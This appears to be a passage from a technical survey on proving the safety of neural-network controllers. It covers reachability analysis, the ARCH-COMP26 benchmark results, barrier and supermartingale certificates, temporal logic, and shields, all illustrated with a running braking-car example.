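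To prove that the system avoids harm, the backward set must contain every state that might lead to harm, though it can also include some that would not. To prove that the system reaches its goal, the set must contain only states that are certain to lead there, though it can miss some of them. Because these sets differ, FaBRIC needs two separate runs to prove both properties, while forward analysis proves them in one.

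Akinwande and colleagues compared FaBRIC with the forward method that Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2026) described in *Verifying Nonlinear Neural Feedback Systems using Polyhedral Enclosures*. On the unicycle with the largest of three networks, they ran FaBRIC with 47 forward steps and three backward ones. It took 385 seconds for the reach property and 409 for the avoid property, while the forward method took 2,928 seconds for both. On an easy benchmark with a cart and a spring, the extra work made FaBRIC about eight times slower overall, though both methods finished within half a minute. The networks in these tests were trained to imitate a conventional controller, not by reinforcement learning.

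The procedure behind the camera-based braking results in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* also combines forward, symbolic and backward analysis.

### Dividing a long task into stages

All these methods delay the growth of the reachable set. Compositional verification restarts it. The engineer divides the task into stages and gives each one a pre-region, where the system may start, and a post-region, where it must finish. The verifier then has to prove two things:

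- From every state in a stage's pre-region, the system safely reaches the post-region.
- Every post-region leads into the pre-region of whichever stage comes next.

The error from one stage doesn't carry over, because the next proof starts from its own small pre-region. If the second condition holds for every possible pair of stages, the system is safe for any sequence of them, however long.

Jothimurugan applied this to the simulated racing car, whose networks were trained with reinforcement learning. The car senses its surroundings with 21 laser beams. It has a separate steering network for each kind of turn, and other networks select between them by predicting which kind of segment the car is in. Tracks can consist of straights and 90-degree and 120-degree turns in either direction. At the start of each segment, the car must be within a strip about 8 cm wide near the middle of the track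 and point within about a quarter of a degree of straight ahead.

The proof covers any track made of these five kinds of segment, including tracks nobody had thought of when the networks were trained. It also allows for wrong predictions about the segment, which do occur. But it took roughly 36,500 hours of computation. Each turn required 1,000 separate checks, which averaged between 6 and 12 hours each, depending on the turn. Only about 5% of the time was spent on the neural networks. Much of the difficulty came from the laser beams, because the verifier has to handle every wall that a beam might hit as a separate case.

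Most of the checks are needed because the controller may notice a new segment late. It acts ten times a second, so the delay can be up to a tenth of a second, in which the car travels up to 24 cm. Without this uncertainty, 20 checks per turn were enough. Straights can be any length, so they needed a different argument. The proof shows that on a straight, the car keeps returning to the same narrow set of positions and headings as it moves forward.

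Stages can also take different amounts of time, which complicates the handover between them. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) handles this for a similar car by allowing 30 steps per segment. In the model, a car that finishes early waits for the next stage, and one that takes longer counts as a failure.

Compositional verification works well for racing tracks because they have natural stages. A car in city traffic, however, may never reliably return to a small, known set of states.

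### The 2026 closed-loop competition

The annual ARCH-COMP competition tests verifiers on whole runs. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks, all on the same hardware. The systems have 2 to 12 state variables, and most runs last 10 to 50 decisions.

| Benchmark | State variables | Decisions | How the controller learned |
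|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | From model predictive control |
| Cart with spring (TORA) | 4 | 10 or 20 | One of three from model predictive control; others not stated |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | From model predictive control |
| VerticalCAS | 3, plus the last advisory | 10 | Not stated |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | Imitation |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 20 | Imitation |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | Imitation |
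| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | Imitation of a known controller |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Not stated |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Reinforcement learning |
| Robot navigation | 4 | 30 | Reinforcement learning |
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | Not stated |

Model predictive control is a conventional method that uses optimisation to plan several steps ahead before every action. Most of the benchmarks therefore provide little direct evidence about reinforcement learning. Verification doesn't require knowing how a network was trained, but training affects how smoothly the network responds to small changes in its input, and so how fast the reachable set grows.

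The docking and navigation benchmarks are the only ones that Sasaki and colleagues describe as trained by reinforcement learning:

| Tool | Docking | Navigation, standard training | Navigation, set-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Unknown after 95 s | Proved in 412 s | Proved in 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | No result listed | Proved in 135 s | Proved in 22 s |
| immrax | No result listed | No result listed | Proved in 33 s |
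| JuliaReach | Unknown after 7 s | Not proved | Proved in 8 s |

In the docking task, a spacecraft approaches another and must stay below a speed limit that falls as the distance shrinks. The physics is linear and the network has only two hidden layers, yet no tool has proved that the spacecraft obeys the limit for the full starting region. Simulated runs look stable, but CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". JuliaReach succeeded only when the range of starting speeds was halved.

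Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, the only nonlinear requirement in the competition. The starting region also leaves little margin. In its worst corner, the spacecraft is moving at 0.396 m/s where the limit is 0.403 m/s, so even a small overestimate of its speed looks like a violation. Akinwande and colleagues had the same difficulty in a version where time advances in fixed steps. None of the six tools they compared, including CLIPPER, verified the docking controller.

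CartPole shows the effect of a long horizon most directly. Its controller acts 50 times a second for ten seconds, and each of the 500 decisions adds some error. CORA was the only tool to prove anything about CartPole, and it did so only after the starting range of each variable was shrunk to 40% of its original size, which leaves less than 3% of the original region.

Larger systems are not always harder to verify. CORA verified the 12-variable quadrotor in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the starting region into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting region one hundredth as wide in each of six variables.

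A tool's answer can also depend on how it models time. In the competition's definition, a controller picks an action and holds it until the next decision, but the tool immrax models the controller as adjusting its action continuously. It found a violation on the single pendulum, where the other three tools proved that the requirement holds.

The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the tools' verdicts hardly changed. The clearest improvement was in speed. JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. The networks are still small, with at most about 1,000 neurons.

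### Training policies that are easier to verify

The navigation benchmark contains two controllers for the same robot, which must pass an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. Both controllers are neural networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The first learned through standard reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network according to its action in one state at a time. The second learned from small sets of nearby states instead of single states, and training adjusted the network according to its possible actions over each whole set.

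CORA verified the second controller about 180 times faster. A network trained on sets tends to act similarly in similar states, so nearby runs stay close together and the reachable set stays small. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting region into 640 parts for the first controller and 25 for the second, and JuliaReach could verify only the second.

This result comes from one pair of networks on a simple task, so the size of the improvement may differ for other networks and tasks. Still, it is far larger than a year's progress in the tools themselves. The competition report doesn't compare how well the two controllers drive, so it's unclear whether the one with the easier proof drives worse.

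Other researchers use verification more directly in training. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) works backwards along a planned path to find the sets of states from which a controller can still follow the path safely, then uses these sets to guide the network's training. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) makes the calculation of reachable sets differentiable. A training program can then calculate how a small change to the network would alter the reachable set, and adjust the network to keep the set away from unsafe states.

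## How can safety be proved for runs of any length?

The verifiers in the previous section followed the braking car second by second, and their bounds loosened at every step. A different kind of proof needs to cover only one step. Suppose we find a set of states that includes every permitted starting state and no collision states, and we show that a car in the set will still be in it one second later. Then the car is in the set after one second, so it is also there after two, and so on forever. A set that a system never leaves once inside is called an invariant.

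Choosing the set is difficult. The set of all states with d > 0 contains no collisions, but it is not an invariant, because a car 5 m away at 20 m/s leaves it within a second. The chosen set must also exclude every state from which the car will crash later.

### An invariant for the braking car

Let S(v) be the distance the car needs to stop from speed v under full braking. It covers v metres in the first second and then has to stop from the lower speed:

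S(0) = 0

S(v) = v + S(max(0, v − 6))

For example, S(12) = 12 + 6 = 18 m. The car's safety margin is the distance it has left minus the distance it needs:

h = d − S(v)

If h is positive, so is d, and the car has not crashed. We still need to show that a positive h stays positive under the car's policy. There are three cases for speeds up to 30 m/s.

During a second of full braking, d falls by v. The stopping distance also falls by v, because S(v) is v plus the stopping distance at the new speed. So h doesn't change.

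When v is between 6 and 30 m/s, the policy brakes less than fully only if x = v − 0.2d is below 1, so d is more than 5v − 5. A second later, the car is more than 4v − 5 away. Its speed is at most v, and its stopping distance is at most 3v. The new h is therefore more than (4v − 5) − 3v = v − 5, which is positive because v is at least 6.

When the car brakes more weakly at up to 6 m/s, S(v) is v. If the car stops within the second, its new margin is d − v, the same as before. If it is still moving after the second, its braking strength was below v. This requires x to be below v/6, so d is more than 4v. A second later, the car is more than 3v away and needs at most v to stop.

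The speed never rises, so the car also stays within the range the proof covers. Every start with a positive h and a speed of up to 30 m/s is therefore safe forever. This includes the starts at 60 to 70 m and 10 to 12 m/s, for which step-by-step boxes could not rule out a collision after five seconds. For these starts, h is at least 60 − 18 = 42 m.

The invariant also includes every starting state from which a collision can be avoided. If h is 0 or less, even full braking from the first second ends in a collision.

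With more careful estimates, the proof works for every speed below 42 m/s. It fails at 42 m/s because a car 210 m away coasts for a second and then needs all of its remaining 168 m to stop. In the crash from the first section, which starts 240 m away at 48 m/s, h drops from 24 m to −24 m in the first second, so tracking h reveals the mistake six seconds before the collision.

### Barrier certificates

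The function h is an example of a barrier certificate. In general, this is a function B on states with three properties:

- B is positive in every permitted starting state.
- B is 0 or less in every unsafe state.
- If B is positive in a state, it is positive in every state that can come next.

The last property concerns a single step, so the neural-network verifiers described earlier can check it. The cersyve and LSNC-ReLU benchmarks in the 2026 verification competition consist of one-step checks for similar certificates.

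The function B is sometimes easier to find if the last property depends on several earlier steps. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses a version in which B only has to stay on the safe side after K safe values in a row. This version also requires checking the first K states of every run.

Every safe system has a barrier certificate, such as the function that equals 1 in every state the system can reach and 0 everywhere else. But calculating that function means solving the original problem, so a practical proof depends on whether a program can find a certificate simple enough to check.

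### Proving that something eventually happens

A car parked 100 m from the obstacle satisfies the barrier certificate forever but makes no progress. Proving progress requires a quantity that keeps falling but can't fall forever.

Computer scientists call such a quantity a ranking function. The distance d is one if the goal is to slow below 1 m/s. Until then, d falls by at least 1 m every second, and the invariant shows that d never reaches 0. A car that starts 60 m away with a positive h must therefore be going slower than 1 m/s within 60 seconds.

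Coming to a complete stop is a stronger requirement, and the car doesn't always meet it. If the car starts at 10 m/s from one exact distance, about 48.27 m, it loses about a fifth of both its speed and its distance every second, so its speed approaches zero but never reaches it. No certificate can therefore prove that the car always stops.

Control engineers more often want to show that a system settles at a target state, such as a drone hovering in place. They use a Lyapunov function V, which is 0 at the target, positive everywhere else and never rises during a run. If V also falls at every step until the system reaches the target, then under standard technical conditions the system converges to it. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions for proving convergence and for three other common tasks. One of these is to prove which starting states lead to the target. Those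 states have to lie in a region where V is at most some number c, since V can't rise above c later.

### The safety value function

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the largest set of states that some controller can keep safe. It begins with a margin l(s), which is positive in safe states and 0 or less in unsafe ones. For the car, l is the distance d. The safety value of a state is the smallest margin that will occur during the run if the controller does as well as possible:

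V(s) = min(l(s), max over a of V(s'))

Here s' is the state that follows s after action a. If disturbances can push the system to several next states, the equation uses the worst of them for each action. A state can be kept safe when its value is positive.

The equation resembles the Bellman equation, but it takes the minimum over a run instead of a discounted sum, so a late collision counts in full and good moments can't offset it. For the car, the best action is always full braking, and the distance is smallest when it stops. That distance is d − S(v), so the car's safety value function is h.

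Replacing the maximum over actions with a given policy's own action makes the equation assess that policy instead of the best possible one. In continuous time, the equation becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation, which gives the method its name.

The grid-based method in the previous section calculates safety values numerically, which becomes impractical beyond a few state variables. A neural network can approximate these values for larger systems. The approximation doesn't prove safety by itself, but a verifier can check whether it is a valid barrier certificate.

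### Certificates for random systems

If chance affects a system, a guarantee may have to allow for a small probability of failure. Suppose a gambler starts with £1, never borrows and plays only games that are fair or worse. The gambler's expected wealth never exceeds £1, so the chance of ever holding £20 is at most 1 in 20. The gambler's wealth is an example of a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value.

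Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, apply this idea to systems that must reach a target while avoiding unsafe states. Written with a number β greater than 1, their certificate is a function C that is never negative and meets these conditions:

- C is at most 1 in every starting state.
- C is at least β in every unsafe state.
- Everywhere outside the target where C is below β, its expected value falls by at least a fixed amount ε in the next step.

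The system then reaches the target safely with a probability of at least 1 − 1/β, which is 95% when β is 20. The steady fall is needed to show that the system arrives, because C can't fall below zero.

If the system only has to avoid harm, C doesn't have to fall, as long as it never rises on average. In the earlier example of the faulty brake line, the car crashes only after three failures in a row, each with a 1% chance. A suitable certificate is the probability of a crash from each situation. It is 1 in a million at the start, 1 in 10,000 after one failure, 1 in 100 after two and 1 after three, and it drops to 0 as soon as the brakes work. Each number is the average of those that can follow it, weighted by their probabilities, which proves the one-in-a-million risk without simulation.

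For larger systems the exact probability is usually unknown, but a certificate can bound it. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) gives the example of a random walk that goes up by 1 with probability 0.51 and down by 1 with probability 0.49, and stops if it reaches 0. Starting from 10, the true chance of reaching 0 is about 67%. A certificate that counts reaching 50 as failing to reach 0 proves that the chance is at least 62%. Moving that limit to 100 raises the bound to 66.4%.

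All these proofs depend on a model of the system, which may change or be uncertain. Lutz and colleagues consider unknown changes in a known part of the state space, such as a spill on a warehouse floor. If C is at least c throughout that part, with c above 1, the system still succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − 1/c or the original guarantee, whichever is lower. In their example, the guarantee for a robot moving between two rooms fell from 88% to 70% after a change in a third room. Calculating this took about a thousandth of the computation needed for a new certificate. If C is below 1 anywhere in the changed area, none of the guarantee can be kept.

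In *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, Mallik and Žikelić (2026) handle probabilities that depend on unknown quantities, such as a failure rate known only to lie in some range. They treat each unknown quantity as an extra state variable that never changes, so a certificate for the enlarged system covers every value in the range. Their algorithms, which they tested on random walks, require the system to be described by polynomials.

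### How programs find certificates

Few systems have a certificate as easy to guess as the car's. The usual way to find one is a loop in which a learner proposes a function and a verifier checks it.

For the car, a learner might start from the textbook braking distance, v²/12, and propose d − v²/12. The verifier finds that this is 2 at 50 m and 24 m/s but −1 a second later, at 26 m and 18 m/s. The formula applies when speed falls continuously, but this car keeps its old speed for a second before each drop.

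The learner might correct for this by proposing d − v²/12 − v/2. Full braking from 6 m/s or more leaves this value unchanged, but the verifier finds a failure at low speed. When the car is 2.5 m from the obstacle and moving at 3 m/s, the value is positive, yet the car hits the obstacle within a second. If the learner next proposes d − S(v), the verifier accepts it for speeds up to 30 m/s.

When the certificate is a neural network, as Lutz and colleagues describe, the learner trains it to meet the conditions at randomly sampled states. The verifier then checks the conditions cell by cell, using branch and bound. If a cell definitely violates a condition, the verifier sends its states back to the learner as counterexamples. The loop ends when every cell passes or time runs out, though a timeout doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

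In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) combine the training and checking halves of the loop. They calculate the bounds during training and penalise the network for the worst possible violation in each cell. When the total penalty reaches zero, the conditions hold everywhere and no separate check is needed. The same penalty can train a controller along with its certificate, so that training favours controllers whose safety is easy to prove.

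The learner can also be a language model. In LLM2Cert, a language model proposes a formula for the certificate and, if needed, one for the controller. SMT solvers or the proof checker Lean then try to prove each condition, and the model receives any counterexamples and failed proofs as feedback. Within five attempts, the system produced verified certificates for 81 of 105 test problems. Without feedback, it would have solved 63.

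Solvers and Lean complemented each other. When Cao and colleagues ran each alone on the 81 successful certificates, solvers confirmed all 41 for systems described by polynomials but only 18 of the other 40. Lean confirmed 34 of those 40, but it took minutes while solvers took seconds. The controllers in these tests are formulas, so the results provide little evidence about large neural-network policies.

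Cao and colleagues also rechecked certificates from five older methods. Those methods had verified 19 systems, in some cases under relaxed conditions, such as leaving out a small area around the target. Only 11 of the 19 passed under the exact conditions.

### Temporal logic and automata

"Never collide" and "reach the goal" are simple specifications. A delivery robot might have to visit two rooms again and again, recharge after each round and never enter a third room. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses such requirements precisely. It combines ordinary statements about the current state with operators about time:

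| Formula | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G p | p is always true | G(d > 0): the car never collides |
| F p | p is eventually true | F(v < 1): the car slows below 1 m/s at some point |
| X p | p is true at the next step | G(shift → X not shift): the gearbox never shifts twice in succession |
| p U q | p stays true until q becomes true, and q does | (v > 0) U (d < 10): the car keeps moving until it is within 10 m |

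The operators can be nested. G F p means that p is true infinitely often, and F G p means that p eventually becomes true and stays true forever.

Whether a robot has satisfied such a formula can depend on its past, so a program translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine with finitely many states that records the relevant part of the past. For the gearbox, the automaton only has to record whether the last step included a shift. For "slow below 1 m/s and never collide", it has three states, which can be labeled waiting, done and failed. Combining the automaton's state with the system's gives an enlarged system whose current state contains all the relevant information.

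The requirement then becomes a condition on the states that a run visits infinitely often. A Streett pair (A, B) requires any run that visits A infinitely often to visit B infinitely often too. In the three-state example, A contains "waiting" and "failed", and B is empty, so the run must eventually leave A for good and stay in "done". Any LTL formula translates into an automaton with a finite list of such pairs.

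Supermartingales can also certify a Streett pair. The certificate W is never negative, and its expected value falls by at least ε whenever the system is in A but not in B. W doesn't rise on average in states outside both sets, but it may rise by any amount in B. Because W can't keep falling forever and can rise on average only in B, the system can't keep returning to A without also returning to B. These conditions must hold throughout an invariant that contains the starting states.

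### When a value function is a certificate

Reinforcement learning already produces a function on states, the value function. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (May 2026), Abate, Contro and colleagues proved that with suitable rewards this function contains a certificate.

Suppose the agent receives 1 point for every step it spends at a target where it then stays, and nothing elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, the value at the target is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. One step away it is 9, because every reward arrives one step later, and two steps away it is 8.1. Subtracting each value from 10 gives

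W = 10 − V

W is 0 at the target, 1 at one step away and 1.9 at two steps away. A policy that moves towards the target lowers W at every step, as a certificate requires.

For a general Streett pair, the agent receives a reward in B and in every state from which it will never visit A or B again. The theorem then has three main assumptions:

- The policy never leaves a known invariant that contains the starting states.
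- From every state in the invariant, it reaches a rewarded state with probability 1.
- From states in A but not in B, the expected time to reach a rewarded state has a fixed upper limit.

Working out which states rule out later visits to A and B is usually unrealistic. This step isn't necessary if the requirement is only to visit some target again and again, because the reward then depends only on the target. For other requirements, Abate and colleagues propose a reward that is positive in B and negative in the rest of A. Defining this reward requires only the specification. However, discounting then applies only to steps that carry a reward, and nobody yet knows how well learning works under those conditions.

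The assumptions predict when the method will succeed, but nobody has to verify them all. If W passes a direct check of the certificate conditions, the proof is valid regardless of how W was obtained. The proof still needs the invariant. For a requirement such as never colliding, the invariant is the whole proof and the value function adds nothing. The theorem helps with requirements that something happen eventually or repeatedly.

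Abate and colleagues tested both rewards on a 20 × 20 grid, where the agent moves in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and slips sideways otherwise. For each of eight temporal specifications, they tested one policy that satisfies it with probability 1 and one that doesn't. The certificates were valid for all eight satisfying policies and invalid for the other eight. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, confirmed the results.

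Abate and colleagues calculated these values exactly, from known probabilities. Values learned from experience contain errors, and even small errors can matter in long runs. With γ = 0.99 and a target 500 steps away, W falls by only about 0.007 in the first step, while values range up to 100. Errors of 0.004 in two neighbouring states could hide this fall. They leave learned values, neural networks and continuous state spaces to future work.

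The limit on expected time also excludes some systems that meet their requirement. A gambler who tosses a fair coin for £1 at a time will eventually go into debt with probability 1, but the expected time until this happens is infinite, so no certificate that must fall by a fixed amount per step can prove it will happen. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) gives rules under which a certificate exists whenever an LTL requirement holds with probability 1. The result covers systems whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but not continuous ones like the car.

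### What learning alone cannot guarantee

Without a model of the system, guarantees for temporal specifications are much weaker. Jothimurugan proved that no learning algorithm can have a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee for safety over an unlimited horizon (see the previous section). In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) showed that an LTL formula allows a PAC guarantee exactly when its truth can always be decided within a fixed number of steps. "No collision in the next 500 steps" meets this condition, but "no collision ever" and "eventually reach the goal" do not.

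Tiny changes in a system can reverse which policy is best. Jothimurugan gives an example that amounts to a choice between two machines, one that never fails and one that always fails at once. Suppose both change slightly, so that the first fails with some tiny probability δ at each step and the second has probability δ of working for ever. The first is now certain to fail eventually, so the second is the better choice. No fixed amount of data can distinguish the two situations for every δ.

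Discounted rewards don't have this problem, because a small enough change in the probabilities changes the values only slightly. For the same reason, replacing a temporal specification with discounted rewards can fail to preserve its requirements. Jothimurugan proved that no method in a broad class of step-by-step translations avoids this, even for simple safety requirements.

A certificate avoids these limits because checking it uses knowledge that samples don't provide, usually a model of which steps are possible. The guarantee may be wrong if that model is wrong.

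### How large a system can be

Methods that divide the state space into cells still face the curse of dimensionality. Kong and colleagues measured this on geometric Brownian motion, a standard random process that they could extend to any number of variables. They required a 95% probability of reaching the target safely:

| State variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
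| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

A February 2026 paper described five variables as roughly the practical limit of its method. An earlier method needed 92,911 cells for two variables and ran out of memory at three. Training a controller together with its certificate was harder still, taking 23 hours for a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft with three state variables.

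For ten variables, Kong and colleagues replaced the cells with a million random samples, which took about a minute and a half. With near certainty, the certificate's conditions then hold in all but about 0.013% of the state space. But nobody knows where the exceptions are, and a run that passes through them has no guarantee. Because the 0.013% is a share of states, it doesn't limit how many runs could fail.

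Without randomness, slightly larger systems are within reach, such as the quadrotor with six state variables in the LSNC-ReLU benchmark.

Much larger systems can be certified if they have a special structure. Alavi and colleagues certified a network of 13,659 oscillators, based on a model of a power grid, in 13 minutes. They also certified a motorway model with 1,000 state variables in nine minutes, using a certificate that looks back over 50,000 steps.

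These systems are monotone, which means that raising any variable now never lowers any variable later. For example, more cars on one stretch of motorway never lead to fewer cars elsewhere. Raising a variable must also never make an unsafe state safe. The highest corner of a cell is then its worst case, and a single simulation from that corner covers every state in the cell. The number of simulations can therefore grow in proportion to the number of variables instead of exponentially. The method needs an accurate simulator that can start from any state, but it doesn't need equations for the system.

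The braking car is not monotone under its policy. If states are ordered by danger, a higher speed and a shorter distance both rank higher. At 10 m/s, a car 45 m away brakes fully and slows to 4 m/s, while a car 50 m away coasts and stays at 10 m/s. The closer car started higher in the order but is now slower, so the order is not preserved. Any policy that brakes harder as danger grows can cause such reversals. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but their motorway and oscillator models were already monotone.

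## What can protect a system whose policy has not been verified?

The certificates in the previous section are mostly proofs about one policy, so an engineer who retrains the policy has to prove its safety again. Many policies are also too large to verify. The alternative is to leave the policy unverified and add a shield, which checks each action before it takes effect and replaces any that could lead to an unsafe state. If the shield is correct, the system is safe whatever the policy proposes, so only the shield needs a proof.

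### A shield for the braking car

The car's shield uses S(v), the distance the car needs to stop from speed v under full braking. If the car brakes with strength u for a second, it will be d − v metres from the obstacle and moving at v − u. The shield permits u only if the car could still stop from there:

d − v − S(v − u) > 0

If u is greater than v, the car stops within the second and S(v − u) counts as 0.

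Suppose a newly trained policy selects coasting when the obstacle is 29 m away and the car is moving at 12 m/s. Coasting would leave the car 17 m from the obstacle at the same speed, but it needs 18 m to stop. The shield therefore blocks coasting and brakes fully. The car is then 17 m from the obstacle at 6 m/s and needs only 6 m to stop.

A permitted action always leaves the car enough room to stop, and some action is always permitted because full braking leaves the safety margin d − S(v) unchanged. A car that starts with a positive margin therefore never crashes. This proof does not depend on the policy, so it also covers speeds of 42 m/s and above, where the proof about the car's own policy failed. In the crash from 240 m at 48 m/s, the shield would have blocked the fatal coasting in the first second.

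The proof depends on the sensor's accuracy. If the rangefinder reads 32 m when the obstacle is 29 m away, the shield calculates that coasting will leave 20 m and permits it. The car is then actually 17 m away, moving at 12 m/s. Even if it brakes fully from then on, it is 5 m away after one second and hits the obstacle during the next.

If the reading is never wrong by more than 3 m, subtracting 3 m from it repairs the shield. A reading of 32 m then counts as 29 m, and the shield blocks coasting. If no braking strength passes the stricter test, the shield brakes fully, which is still safe because it doesn't reduce the true margin. The stricter shield also brakes earlier. At 12 m/s, the original shield permits coasting at any distance above 30 m. The stricter one blocks it at any reading of 33 m or less, so if the sensor reads 3 m short, it can block coasting when the obstacle is still 36 m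 away.

### Backup controllers

When the shield overrides the policy, a backup controller has to choose the action. For the car, that controller applies full braking. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as a monitor that measures the safety margin, a fallback policy, and a mechanism that determines when and how the fallback takes over.

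A backup controller can be much less capable than the learned policy because it only has to keep the system safe, so it can be simple enough to verify. But the system has to switch to the backup while the backup can still keep it safe, and a weaker backup requires an earlier switch. If the car's backup braked more gently, with a strength of 3, the car would need 12 + 9 + 6 + 3 = 30 m to stop from 12 m/s. The shield would have to block coasting at 42 m instead of 30 m.

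### Computing a shield for a finite model

Few systems have a formula as simple as S(v). Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute shields for finite models by treating safety as a game. The system chooses an action, and its opponent, the environment, chooses any outcome that the model allows. A program then works out which states are lost:

1. It marks every unsafe state as lost.
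2. It marks a state as lost if every available action could lead to a lost state.
3. It repeats the second step until it finds no more lost states.

The shield permits an action only if every possible outcome avoids the lost states. For the car at 12 m/s, the first pass of step 2 marks distances up to 12 m as lost. The second pass extends this to 18 m, because even full braking from 18 m leaves the car 6 m away at 6 m/s, which is a lost state. Further passes change nothing at this speed, and the boundary is exactly S(12).

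Alshiekh and colleagues' example is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while a valve is open, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The program combines the tank model and an automaton that records how long the valve has held its current setting into a game with 602 states. The resulting shield stops the valve from being opened when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since three seconds of maximum inflow could take the tank from 94 litres to its limit.

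The model leaves out how the water level affects the heater's energy use, which the agent has to learn. A safety model can therefore be much simpler than the real system, as long as it includes everything that could affect safety.

A designer can place a shield before the policy, where it supplies a list of permitted actions, or after it, where it replaces unsafe choices. Placing the shield after the policy also works with a finished policy that can't take such a list as input.

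### Filters for continuous systems

Control engineers usually call a shield for a continuous system a safety filter. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, distinguish three main types:

- A predictive filter simulates what would follow the proposed action, or searches for a safe continuation, while the system is running.
- A reachability filter uses the largest safe set, found by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, and intervenes only when an action would leave it. The car's shield is of this type.
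- A barrier-function filter slows the system down gradually as it approaches the edge of a known safe set.

Suppose a barrier-function filter lets the car's margin shrink by at most a quarter each second. At 48 m and 12 m/s, the margin is 30 m, and coasting for a second would reduce it to 18 m. The filter requires at least 22.5 m, so the car has to brake with a strength of at least 2.25. Coasting would still have been safe, but braking gently at this point avoids a sudden stop later.

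For robots with many state variables, researchers often train a neural network to estimate the safety margin. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) looks for an action that such a network rates as safe and that is as close as possible to the proposed one. If it finds none, it uses a learned fallback policy. This makes filters practical for larger systems, but safety is no longer proven unless someone verifies the network.

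### When some risk is acceptable

A shield that blocks every action with any chance of harm may block almost everything. Designers often accept a small risk instead, but a shield that checks each action separately can't enforce a limit on the total risk. Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give an example in which every run includes one unavoidable 10% risk and the policy can add two more. A common type of shield permits both, which raises the total risk to 27.1%.

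Heck and colleagues also proved that no shield can enforce such a limit and still permit every safe policy. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms. Each room offers a harmless action and one that always causes harm, and the total risk must not exceed 50%. A policy that chooses the harmful action in only one room meets the limit, while a policy that chooses it in both causes harm every time. If the robot is in the first room and proposes the harmful action, the shield can't distinguish between these policies, because it has no information about what the robot would have done in the second room.

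In experiments, a pessimistic shield, which assumes the worst about the other room, permitted no more than a classical shield did. An optimistic shield, which assumes the best, blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but it doesn't guarantee that the system stays within the limit.

Heck and colleagues' compromise starts with the strictest shield and adds permissions one at a time, checking after each that even the worst permitted policy stays within the limit. The resulting shields are safe and much more permissive, but they can need a large record of past decisions. The method also can't add permissions until a run ends, because updating the shield during a run can let through an unsafe policy even though every version of the shield is safe.

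### Building the model from data

The most common objection to shields is that they need a model of the system, and designers often use reinforcement learning because they don't have one. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) don't assume that the designer knows the transition probabilities. They try each action in each state many times in a simulator and calculate a range for every probability. If 100 out of 1,000 trials lead to state B, for example, a 95% confidence interval for the true probability is about 8.2% to 12.0%. They then design the shield for the worst probabilities within these ranges.

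It also keeps track of a budget, which is the probability of a violation that is still acceptable. Before each action, the policy divides the budget among the possible next states. With a budget of 5% and a 10% chance of reaching B instead of A, it could assign 32% to B and 2% to A:

0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2% = 5%

If the chance of reaching B could be as high as 12%, the same division comes to 5.6%, and the shield rejects it.

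Dividing the budget in advance avoids the problem of the two rooms. Before the coin toss, the policy has to divide its 50% budget between the rooms, for instance as 100% for the first and 0% for the second. This division determines in which room the shield blocks the harmful action.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that the shield keeps the risk below the chosen limit during and after training if the true probabilities lie within the learned ranges. They set the confidence in the ranges at 95%. The shield permits, at least approximately, every policy that is safe for all probabilities in the ranges, so it becomes less restrictive as the data narrow the ranges.

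The shielding method was tested on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and the game Pacman. The shields' models had at most 4,950 states. For Pacman, the model leaves out the coins, which can be in up to 2²⁸ arrangements, and tracks only Pacman and the ghost, which takes 4,624 states.

The shields kept the risk within its limit in all the tests. Shields that used a single best estimate of each probability often let the risk exceed the limit when data were scarce. Each evaluation used only 15 runs, too few to measure a 5% risk precisely, so the proof is stronger evidence than the tests.

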